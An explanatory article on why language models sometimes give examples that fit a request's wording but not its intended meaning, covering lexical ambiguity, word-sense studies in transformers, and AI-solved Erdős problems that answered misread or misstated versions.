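# Language models that give examples fitting the words but not the meaning, and the effect of prompts that permit "unknown"

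## What it means to fit the words but not the request

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue or answer text a person gives it. People often ask language models for examples, such as a firm of a certain kind or a mathematical object with certain properties. Sometimes the model names a real thing that matches the wording but is of no use to the person who asked, because the match depends on a second meaning of one word in the request.

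This mistake is different from the better-known one in which a model makes something up, though the two are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for the remedy. Users and developers sometimes add a line to the prompt (the text that a model receives) saying that "unknown" is an acceptable reply. This may well help when the model has no answer, but its effect is less clear when the model has found something that answers one reading of the request.

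### The definition

The *description* is the set of conditions that a requested example must meet. Many words have more than one *sense*, or meaning, which is called *lexical ambiguity*. A description containing such words can be understood as a request for different things. A *reading* of the description assigns one sense to each word, and the *intended reading* is the one the asker had in mind.

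An example fits a description literally if at least one permissible reading of the description makes every condition true of it. It fits as intended if the asker's own reading makes every condition true. A *literal but unintended example* fits literally but fails at least one condition under the asker's reading.

A reading is permissible only if the language has that sense of the word and the grammar of the sentence allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "I want to see you duck", in which "duck" cannot mean the bird. A single reading must also satisfy all the conditions. Nothing ordinary fits "a bank that pays interest and slopes down to the water", because neither a riverbank nor a savings bank does both.

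In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis gave a precise form to the idea of fitting on some reading. He argued that an ambiguous sentence is, strictly speaking, neither true nor false. Only its disambiguations, the versions in which each word has one fixed sense, are true or false. The closest the sentence itself can come to truth is to be "true on some disambiguation". Leaving aside sentences that lack a truth value for other reasons, it can be true on all its disambiguations, false on all of them, or true on some and false on others. Applied to the sentence "x meets the description", this sorts a model's replies fairly well. If the sentence is true on every disambiguation, x is a good example whatever the asker meant, and if it is false on every one, x is plainly wrong. The mixed case includes all the literal but unintended examples, along with good examples that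 fail a reading nobody had in mind.

Lewis noted that "Fred went to the bank" is ambiguous even when Fred visited a branch on the riverside, which makes the sentence true in both senses. Similarly, a right answer in a test does not prove that the model took each word as the asker did, because the example may fit several readings. Lewis also allowed "mixed" disambiguations, in which a word that occurs twice takes a different sense each time. With a mixed disambiguation, even a contradiction can have an example, since any riverbank is "a bank that is not a bank".

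### A worked example

In a made-up example, someone asks a model for "a bank that holds no money and never closes", and the model names the north bank of the Loire.

The description contains three conditions: the thing is a bank, it holds no money, and it never closes. If the asker wants a financial firm that keeps no cash on its premises and serves customers at all hours, an online bank might fit. The Loire's north bank meets all three conditions only if "bank" means the land beside a river. It is not a financial firm, so it fails the first condition in the asker's sense and is a wrong answer, even if it meets the other two.

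"Bank", "money" and "close" all have several senses here. "Money" can mean cash or it can include deposits, and "close" can mean to shut for the night or to go out of business. One can find which word caused the shift in meaning by replacing each in turn with a phrase that has only the intended sense, then checking whether the example still fits. The Loire still fits "a bank that holds no cash and never closes" and "a bank that holds no money and never shuts for the night". It does not fit "a financial firm that holds no money and never closes", so the shift comes entirely from "bank".

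The meaning of "money" determines whether a good answer exists. An online bank holds no cash but plenty of deposits. If the asker also counts deposits as money, hardly any working bank would qualify as having none, and the best reply might be that there is no such bank.

The two senses of "bank" in this example are unrelated in present-day English, which linguists call homonymy. When a word has several related senses, they call it polysemy. "Bank" shows this as well, because a blood bank is a store that people add to and draw from, much as they do with a savings bank. A hospital blood bank that works day and night holds no money and never closes, and a reader might take longer to see what is wrong with that answer than with the riverbank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats polysemy as ambiguity between closely related meanings, and notes that many cognitive linguists see no principled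 line between polysemy and homonymy. The definition used here doesn't depend on such a line, since it covers any shift of sense, large or small.

### Other ways to get an example wrong

If the model had replied with the "Halcyon Zero Bank of Geneva", a name made up for this paragraph, it would have named a bank that does not exist, which researchers usually call a hallucination. Looking up the name would expose the error, whereas looking up the Loire would only confirm that the river has a north bank.

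The Bank of England would be a different kind of wrong answer. It exists, but it is a financial institution that holds money, not a riverbank, so it is wrong under every sense of the words.

Vagueness is harder to separate from ambiguity, because both leave it unclear what a request covers. A vague word has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but it isn't obviously ambiguous. "Bat" is ambiguous without being obviously vague. If someone asks for "a small bank" and the model names one with forty branches, the asker may not consider that small, but the model has still used "small" in the sense the asker meant.

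A word can also be general. "Aunt" has one meaning that covers a mother's sister and a father's sister, without specifying which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the trouble this causes. A diner who orders filet mignon and gets it raw will protest that this is not what he meant, though the same raw meat would be right at the butcher's. "Filet mignon" has the same sense in both places, but the waiter has ignored a condition that the diner did not need to state.

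Ambiguity and generality are often hard to tell apart. The entry mentions *Smith v. United States*, a case about whether a law on "using" a firearm in a crime covered a gun that someone traded for drugs. People will disagree about whether trading the gun is a second sense of "use" or falls under the ordinary sense, which doesn't specify how a thing is used. A count of literal but unintended examples therefore depends partly on how finely the person counting divides senses.

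### What the words mean and what the speaker means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and held that the speaker's meaning depends wholly on the speaker's intentions.

Hearers work out those intentions by assuming that speakers cooperate. Grice's Cooperative Principle is that a contribution should suit the accepted purpose of the conversation. His more specific maxims are to give enough information but not too much, try to be truthful, be relevant and be clear. A bank clerk who directs a customer to the riverside says something true but breaks the maxim of relevance.

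A hearer can also miss a speaker's meaning without mistaking the sense of any word. Someone who answers "Could you close the door?" with "Yes" and stays seated has missed the request. In Grice's example, a driver says she is low on gas and is told there is a station around the corner. "Station" does not mean "open station", but the remark would be pointless if the person replying thought the station was closed. Grice called such an unstated suggestion a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel it without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

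The riverbank reply goes wrong at an earlier step, because a hearer has to settle what "bank" means before asking what the speaker was hinting at. A literal but unintended example is therefore a narrow kind of misunderstanding, and not every correct but unhelpful reply is one.

### Walking across the English Channel

The definition can be harder to apply to real questions. In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an essay in *The Economist* about questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprints the exchanges. Asked "What's the world record for walking across the English Channel?", GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter and Bender had meant the question as nonsense, but a commenter in an online discussion replied that it was sensible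 and that the true answer was 11 hours, by an asylum seeker who walked through the Channel Tunnel.

The walk did take place. *Migrant who walked the Channel Tunnel, in court* (2015), from the German broadcaster DW, reports that Abdul Rahman Haroun, a 40-year-old from Sudan, climbed the security fences on 4 August 2015 and walked for 12 hours in the dark while trains passed him at up to 160 kilometres an hour. He got close to the British exit and was the first person to walk almost all of the tunnel's 50 kilometres. Quartz's *A Sudanese migrant walked almost the entire Channel Tunnel* gives the time as 11 hours, as the commenter does.

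The word "almost" may not rule out a crossing. The tunnel is longer than the Channel is wide at that point, and its English mouth lies inland near Folkestone, so a man who had come close to the exit had very probably passed beneath all of the water. The claim is weaker on two other points. The DW report describes him as walking "under" the Channel, which counts as walking "across" it only if "across" covers any route from one side to the other. His time, which one news outlet gave as 11 hours and another as 12, is at most the best known, and hardly a record in the usual sense of a time that some organisation has measured and recognised.

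Even if "walking" is read loosely, it is not the fastest known time. The Los Angeles Times' *Corona del Mar Man Strolls Across Channel* (1987) reports that the Californian lawyer Daniel Hodes crossed from England to France in just under six hours, standing upright on two pontoon-like floats and pushing himself along with a double-bladed paddle. An Austrian, Helmut Strohmaier, had taken almost 10 hours in 1985. Hodes also has the better claim to a record. The Channel Swimming Association gave his time, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney Takes Stroll on Ocean for 26 Miles*, about a later outing in Hawaii, credits him with a place in the Guinness Book of World Records for this and similar crossings. The same article describes the Hawaiian outing as "well, sort of walked".

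Hofstadter and Bender meant ordinary walking over open sea, which nobody has done, so both men's times are literal but unintended answers to their question. Whether an example is unintended depends on the asker as well as the words. If a quizmaster who remembered Hodes had asked the same question, six hours would have been the intended answer.

This case is less clear than the riverbank. "Across" may have a single general sense that leaves the route open, as "aunt" leaves open the side of the family, and paddling upright on floats could pass for a borderline case of walking. The literal but unintended answer here came from a person. GPT-3's answers are easier to classify, because they look invented. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes, which matches none of these crossings, and then 10 hours and 33 minutes when Sejnowski repeated the question.

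### Abstention and over-commitment

*Abstention* means declining to answer, for instance by saying "unknown" or "I don't know". "Nobody has walked across the Channel" is not an abstention, because it makes a claim that could be false. Sejnowski also tried a prompt saying that the model would reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, and GPT-3 then gave that reply to the Channel question. That reply counts as an abstention in that it gives no time, but unlike "unknown" it also labels the question nonsensical.

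*Over-commitment* is giving a definite answer when the right reply was to abstain, say that nothing fits, or ask what the person meant. All the replies in this table are invented except GPT-3's time for crossing the Channel.

| Situation | Request | Right reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example exists and the model has the facts | A central bank in London | The Bank of England | "Unknown" (needless abstention) |
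| An answer exists but the model lacks the facts | The first customer of a certain village branch | "I don't know" | A plausible name (over-commitment) |
| Nothing fits the intended reading | The record for walking across the Channel, as Hofstadter and Bender meant it | "Nobody has done it" | "18 hours and 33 minutes" (over-commitment) |
| The words leave the request open | "Is the bank safe?", with no context | "Do you mean a riverbank or a financial firm?" | A report on a firm's finances (over-commitment) |

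A literal but unintended example is only sometimes a case of over-commitment. Suppose again that a model names the Loire when the asker wants a financial firm. If no firm meets the conditions, the model has over-committed. "Unknown" would have been a better answer, and "there is none" better still. If a suitable online bank exists, the model should have named it, and "unknown" would have avoided a wrong answer without meeting the request.

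## How models choose between the meanings of a word

A model asked for a bank that holds no money and never closes may name an online firm or the north bank of the Loire. The answer depends on how the model interprets the word "bank", which is spelled the same in both senses.

### How context reaches a word

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. At this point "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector. In "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", the vector for "bank" takes in information from "fishing", so it differs from the vector for "bank" after "I am trying to make a deposit". This difference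 distinguishes the two senses and changes which words the model predicts are likely to come next, so the model need not pick a sense from a list.

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which a token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it, but not on the ones after it. In English requests, conditions usually come after the noun. In "a bank that holds no money and never closes", the conditions therefore don't affect the vector for "bank", and the model can combine them with the noun only at later tokens.

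The timing of this choice can go wrong. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studied this mainly in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The test used 20 words with several senses. Each word came with a clue to its meaning, such as a fishing rod for "bank", and two yes/no questions, such as whether the bank is a geographical feature and whether it is a financial institution. Gemma almost always answered both questions correctly when it saw only the bare sentences, but did so much less often when up to five unrelated sentences were mixed in.

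Lepori and colleagues' explanation is that two processes run in parallel through the layers: the vector for "bank" takes in information from the clue, while the vectors for the question's words take in information from "bank". If the second process gets ahead of the first, the answer rests on a vector whose sense is still unsettled, and later improvements to that vector come too late to help. Two interventions support this. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy only when done in roughly the first half of the layers. Copying the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one raised accuracy, whereas adding random noise did little. However, Lepori and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each question and counted a success if any of them worked, which inflates the gain. They also designed the distracting sentences to strain the model, so the results don't give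 an error rate for ordinary use.

### Where the two senses separate

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra followed ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. These models range from 117 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Each pair of sentences used one word in two senses, as in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". Some pairs had related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device.

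At each layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors, which is 0 when both point the same way. They also converted each vector directly into next-word probabilities, P for one sentence and Q for the other, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This is the sum over all words of P × log(P/Q). It is 0 when P and Q are the same, and it is large when words that are likely under P are very unlikely under Q.

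| Model | Distance in early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

These distances are for words with unrelated senses. The vectors moved apart and then partly back together, while the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the divergence between predictions rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. This is possible because two vectors can be similar overall and still differ in the few directions that determine the next word.

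Scott and colleagues then moved a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its computation. This had little effect in early layers. In late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The late-layer result is partly expected, because a model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector, so replacing that vector largely replaces the prediction.

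Some of the test sentences are a bigger problem. One pair in the swapping experiment was "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical up to "bank", so a decoder-only model must give the word the same vector in both, and any difference has to arise later. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" cannot reflect "river", which comes after it. A control with reordered sentences, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat, gave much smaller distances, so position alone does not explain the result. However, the reordered sentences shared all their words and the test pairs did not, so part of the measured gap may come from different neighbouring words rather than different senses.

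### Noticing that a sentence is ambiguous

A model can choose the right sense without recognizing that there was more than one, and early tests mostly measured whether models could recognize this. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English examples. Each has two sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. About a third are ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" implies that they are a couple only if it means they are married to each other.

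In one test, the model had to write out the different readings of a sentence and give the right verdict for each. Crowdworkers judged 32% of GPT-4's disambiguations correct, compared with 90% of the dataset's own. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 contradicted itself by agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second. The 32% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 chooses the wrong sense, because the test asked for all the readings rather than the likeliest. In a sample of the ambiguous examples, only a fifth were ambiguous because of the meaning of a word.

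Other models of that period did no better at a simpler task. In *Análise de ambiguidade linguística em modelos de linguagem de grande escala (LLMs)*, Moraes, Silvério and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini whether each of 120 Brazilian Portuguese sentences was ambiguous. Half of the sentences were. ChatGPT 3.5 was right 28.75% of the time. Gemini was right 49.58% of the time, largely because it called nearly every sentence ambiguous.

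*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by changing the sentences slightly. The researchers began with 40 ambiguous sentences of three types. In the syntactic type, the grammar allows two structures, as in "The man saw the woman with the telescope". The lexical type depends on a word with two senses, and the phonological type on words that sound alike. The researchers then changed the word order or replaced a key word with a synonym, which keeps the ambiguity, or with a random or rhyming word, which usually removes it. For example, replacing "telescope" with "book" leaves one sensible reading, because people don't use books to see. These changes produced 1,529 sentences. The researchers asked four small open models whether each sentence was ambiguous, using eight versions of the prompt.

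| Model | Syntactic | Lexical | Phonological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.6% | 49.1% | 78.1% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 36.0% | 40.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 46.2% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | 52.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

Most of the lexical sentences were unambiguous, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten all four models on them. Gemma answered "yes" almost every time.

A simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could tell ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 90% accuracy, so the vectors held more information than the models' answers. But Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this only on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and the classifier may have learned little more than which objects people look through. The yes/no format may also understate what models can do. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found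 that many models favour one answer when they have to reply in a single word, but that detecting ambiguity is still hard when they can reason first.

### What newer models do

Language models now nearly always choose the right sense of a word in ordinary text. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage with one marked word and a numbered list of that word's dictionary senses. Over 4,861 such items, GPT-5.5 chose correctly 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. Always choosing the word's most common meaning would have scored 61.6%. Many of the errors involved distinctions that expert lexicographers also disagree about, and when the researchers merged those senses, all three models reached almost 99%. That higher figure is the better guide for meanings as different as a riverbank and a savings bank.

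Philippov and colleagues point out that both figures are upper limits, because the models did not have to generate the senses themselves. The passages also came from ordinary writing, with up to six neighbouring sentences for context, whereas someone asking for an example may type only a dozen words.

When the context doesn't settle a word's meaning, it makes sense to ask, but models seldom do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several older models recognise ambiguity when asked about it but rarely ask a clarifying question. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Given ambiguous queries and up to ten turns with a simulated user, the models tried to answer in the first turn and often made wrong assumptions. Ambiguous names also lead models to miss answers. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), the share of correct answers that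 GPT-5 found fell from 71% to 48% when the questions contained such names.

### Recorded mistakes with everyday words

The closest recorded cases are in *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024), for which Sedova, Litschko and colleagues collected 49 names that each belong to both a company and something else, such as a fruit, a person or a mythical figure. They first checked that six models could describe both. They then asked for a property that only one of the two has, and scored whether the reply was about the right one, even if its facts were wrong. The table also includes an error by Google's Gemini that Lepori and colleagues recorded.

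| Request | Model and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Provide the gender for Amazon" | Mixtral, 2024 | It replied that a company has no gender |
| "Provide the date of birth for a person Boeing" | Mixtral, 2024 | It replied that Boeing is a company, not a person |
| "Provide the date of birth for Boeing" | All six models, 2024 | None took Boeing to be the founder, William E. Boeing |
| A follow-up question about a bank, after a message that implied a riverbank | Gemini, 11 September 2024 | It first took the bank as a riverbank, then as a financial institution |

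When asked for a date of birth, some models gave the year a company was founded. This is the closest to a literal but unintended answer, because if the name is taken to mean a company, "birth" can loosely mean its founding.

However, these requests were for a fact or judgement about a named thing, not for an example that meets a description. Outside mathematics, where technical terms cause similar trouble, the only accounts of models giving examples that fit the words but not the meaning seem to be anecdotes and invented illustrations. There seems to be no published case that gives the prompt, model and date, and no count of how often this happens.

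An undated student paper, *Ambiguous by Design*, compares open requests such as "Describe the pitch" with clearer versions, and reports more unsupported claims in replies to the ambiguous ones. Its figures are best left aside, because it uses only 40 pairs of prompts and its sections are inconsistent about which models were tested and how much the errors rose. It also describes the AmbiEnt result as GPT-4 choosing the wrong interpretation 68% of the time, which is not what that test measured.

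### Whether the conditions can favour the wrong sense

A model might choose the wrong sense of a word because that sense makes the other conditions in the description easier to meet. No study seems to have tested this hypothesis directly.

Invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose that 95% of the things people call banks are firms and 5% are riverbanks, and that 1% of the firms and all of the riverbanks hold no money and never close. Among the banks that meet both conditions, riverbanks then outnumber firms by about five to one (0.05 × 1 against 0.95 × 0.01). A model that looked for anything called a bank that met the conditions would usually choose a riverbank.

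A person would weigh the senses differently, by considering how likely someone who meant a riverbank would be to write this description. Hardly anyone would bother to specify that a riverbank holds no money, because riverbanks meet that condition so easily. Including the condition is therefore evidence against that sense.

The words "money" and "closes" also favour the financial sense of "bank", since they often appear near the word when it has that meaning. A model that relied only on such associations would choose the right sense. If the conditions do favour the wrong sense, the effect probably arises after the model has processed the noun, while it is searching for an answer.

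The available evidence is indirect. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) showed that adding a word linked to one sense of an ambiguous word can make a translation system choose that sense. This is evidence that association affects the choice, but it doesn't show whether the choice also depends on how easily a condition can be met.

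In an experiment by Sedova and colleagues, models chose the less favoured reading of a name in about 75% of cases where the requested property made it the right one, compared with 85% for the favoured reading. The rest of a request therefore does influence which meaning a model chooses. But when the requested property was gender, all six models failed to read "Amazon" as the mythical Amazon, the only reading that has one. The researchers attribute this to the fame of the company, measured by views of its Wikipedia page. Models can therefore choose a common meaning even when the requested property does not fit it.

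A direct test would keep the intended sense fixed and vary only how hard the conditions are to meet. Researchers could repeatedly ask a model for "a financial bank" and for "a bank", adding one condition at a time, and count how often it answers the second request with a riverbank as fewer financial banks meet the conditions.

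## Mathematical answers that satisfy the statement as written

Researchers seem not to have counted literal but unintended examples for everyday words, but they have made a similar count in mathematics. Mathematicians define their terms exactly, but different authors can define the same term differently, and a problem that uses such a term has several readings.

### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

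The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind many unsolved problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists them and labels each one open or solved. "Open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that were open at the time (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and part of the system then checks them. In this run, 212 responses passed the check. A team of mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant fields, narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

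The team marked 12 of the 212 responses as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 received these grades:

| Grade | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (about 79%) did not address the intended problem. Many of these 50 were trivial, but not all. The first round of human checking left only 27 candidates, so it must have set aside at least 36 technically correct answers, presumably because even non-specialists could see that they did not address the intended problem.

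The 79% is a share of the correct answers. Aletheia may have misread a much smaller share of the problems, because an unintended reading is often much easier to solve than the intended problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system misreads 10% of 700 problems and solves 70% of those, but solves only 2% of the problems it reads properly. It would produce 49 correct answers to the wrong problem and about 13 to the right one, which is almost exactly Aletheia's result. On easier questions, the same rate of misreading would mean that a far smaller share of the correct answers addressed the wrong problem.

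Of the 13 good answers, only 4 appear to be new. The solutions to the other 9 were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, since it mixes new solutions with retrieved ones and relies on the site's "open" labels. The grading was also slightly subjective. Five mathematicians judged Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it and one rejected it over a step described in the answer as standard, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

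### Why correct answers missed the problem

Feng and colleagues name three causes. In some cases the website had copied a problem wrongly or left out a condition, and in others the mistake was in Erdős's own writing. Most often, the problem used a term or symbol with more than one accepted definition, and Aletheia chose a different one from the site's. They don't give a count for each cause, but if "most" means more than half, differences in definition explain at least 26 of the 50.

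One of their examples is convolution, a way of combining two functions f and g into a third. In additive convolution, the value at n is the sum of f(a) × g(b) over all ordered pairs of positive whole numbers with a + b = n. In Dirichlet convolution, the sum is over the pairs with a × b = n. If f and g always equal 1, the additive convolution at 6 is 5, because five pairs add to 6, and the Dirichlet convolution is 4, because four pairs multiply to 6.

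The word "complete" has a weak and a strong sense. In one common usage, a sequence of whole numbers is complete if every large enough number is a sum of distinct terms, and strongly complete if this remains true after removing any finite number of terms. The powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are complete, since every positive whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 2. They are not strongly complete, because without the 1 every sum is even. A model that offers the powers of 2 to someone who used "complete" in the strong sense has given an example that fits the word but not the intended meaning.

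How far the model is at fault depends on the cause. Solving the problem as printed was reasonable if the site had dropped a condition or if Erdős's own wording contained an error, which specialists can also miss. The researchers share the blame for clashes of definition. They had not given Aletheia the conventions set out on the site, so it had to choose between two valid readings. A careful human solver in that position would say which definition the solution used, or solve both versions. The grades don't show whether Aletheia ever recognised the intended reading and chose an easier one anyway.

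A solver could also treat an easy solution to a problem Erdős thought worth asking as a sign that it may have misread the problem, but rejecting every easy solution would have discarded some of the 13 good answers. Some of the open problems were easy. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

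### Problem 75

Problem 75 had an error that was much harder to notice. The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with some pairs joined. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that joined vertices always have different colours. An independent set is a set of vertices with no two joined.

The problem on the site was whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, that meets the following condition. For every ε > 0, every large enough finite piece of the graph, with n vertices, contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices. Such a graph would need uncountably many colours, even though a large part of each of these finite pieces could share a single colour.

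Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The answer was correct, and the problem as listed was not trivial. The researchers learned only from outside experts that Erdős had meant something else. The site had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but he had misstated the problem there. He stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another 1995 paper.

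A stronger version of the problem, in which the independent sets must contain at least a fixed fraction of the n vertices, shows the effect of the error most clearly. The correct statement requires the whole graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices, but the listed version omitted this condition. A different Google DeepMind model solved the listed version. It took a very large ordered set, made a vertex for every pair (x, y) with x before y, and joined each (x, y) to each (y, z).

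Any n of these vertices include an independent set of at least n/4 vertices. If we toss a coin for each element of the ordered set, we can keep the pairs whose first element lands heads and whose second lands tails. No two of the kept pairs are joined, because the element they shared would have to land both heads and tails. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least a quarter of them.

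The model's proof that the graph needs ℵ₁ colours contained an invalid step, which the researchers repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis (that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers). Under this assumption, the graph meets every condition in the listed statement. But it has more than ℵ₁ vertices, so it fails the condition that Erdős left out.

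This case is more like the raw filet mignon than the riverbank, because the answer ignores an unstated condition rather than changing the sense of a word. However, a limit on the number of vertices is much harder to guess than a diner's preference for cooked meat, which a waiter can easily infer.

### Problem 728

The error in problem 728 is easier to check by hand. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the original wording, a and b had to be larger than ε × n, and the gap had to be larger than C × log n, for given positive constants ε and C.

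This wording allowed a and b to be as large as n. If both equal n, the gap is also n, and the condition requires only that n! × n! divide itself. Since n is far larger than log n when n is large, this choice solves the problem as worded for every C and every ε below 1.

For n = 18, log n is about 2.9. Setting a = b = 18 gives a gap of 18, but this is of no mathematical interest because the divisibility is automatic. With a = 12 and b = 9, the gap is 3, which is still larger than log n. The divisibility is not automatic here, but it holds because 18! × 3! is 221 times 12! × 9!.

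*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how the statement changed. The new version covers only small values of ε and adds an upper limit. The gap must now lie between C × log n and C′ × log n, for any C′ larger than C. With C = 1 and C′ = 2, the gap for n = 18 must be between about 2.9 and 5.8, so a gap of 3 qualifies but a gap of 18 does not.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how an AI proof led to the change. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Harmonic's Aristotle system had proved the result in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Aristotle had worked from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and it was unclear which version Erdős had intended. Forum contributors agreed that Barreto's proof settled one version and counted only as a partial result.

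The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had settled on. It replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a checked proof. The systems had solved the intended problem almost as soon as people agreed on what it was. The contributors came to regard this as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved on its own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

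### What a machine-checked proof settles

Barreto's first proof was in Lean, but people still disagreed about whether it solved the problem. A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Firsching and colleagues illustrate this with the sum 1 / 2 * 2. The answer is 1 in fractions but 0 in natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. If the statement doesn't specify the kind of number, Lean infers it from both sides of the equation, including the solver's answer. The answer therefore affects what the question means, and a solver can prove either "equals 1" or "equals 0". Both proofs are valid, but someone who wanted to know what twice a half is would accept only the first. Declaring in advance that the answer is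 a fraction removes the problem.

Real cases are harder to notice. One Lean definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, so it required every coefficient to be odd. But in Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, so even 1 + x has coefficients of 0, which is even, for x², x³ and so on. No polynomial could meet the definition, and a correct proof of that would have been useless.

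Contributors have fixed 291 such mistakes in Formal Conjectures, a public library of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Of these, 252 arose in translation into Lean, 23 arose because the source left a convention unstated, and 16 came from an error in the source or a later copy of it. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the library, and the proofs and disproofs it finds mainly expose faulty statements. As with Aletheia, a faulty statement is often much easier to prove or disprove than the intended one.

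Only 6.5% of Aletheia's graded answers were correct as intended. A complete Lean proof would close only part of this gap, although *LeanMarathon* (2026), which cites the figure, says that it closes the gap. A perfect check of the proofs would have removed the 137 flawed answers, but only 13 of the remaining 63, about 21%, solved the intended problem. Feng and colleagues themselves say that formal verification cannot help with misinterpreted statements. The claim is more reasonable for LeanMarathon's own system, which receives its target statements in a separate file. The system cannot pick the wrong definition if somebody has already written the right one into the formal statement, but then it depends on that person having read the problem correctly.

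The word "density" has caused this trouble. The density of a set of whole numbers is, roughly, the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. Sometimes this share never settles. For the set of numbers with an odd number of digits, it keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. That set has a lower density of about 9% and an upper density of about 91%, but it has no natural density because natural density requires the share to settle.

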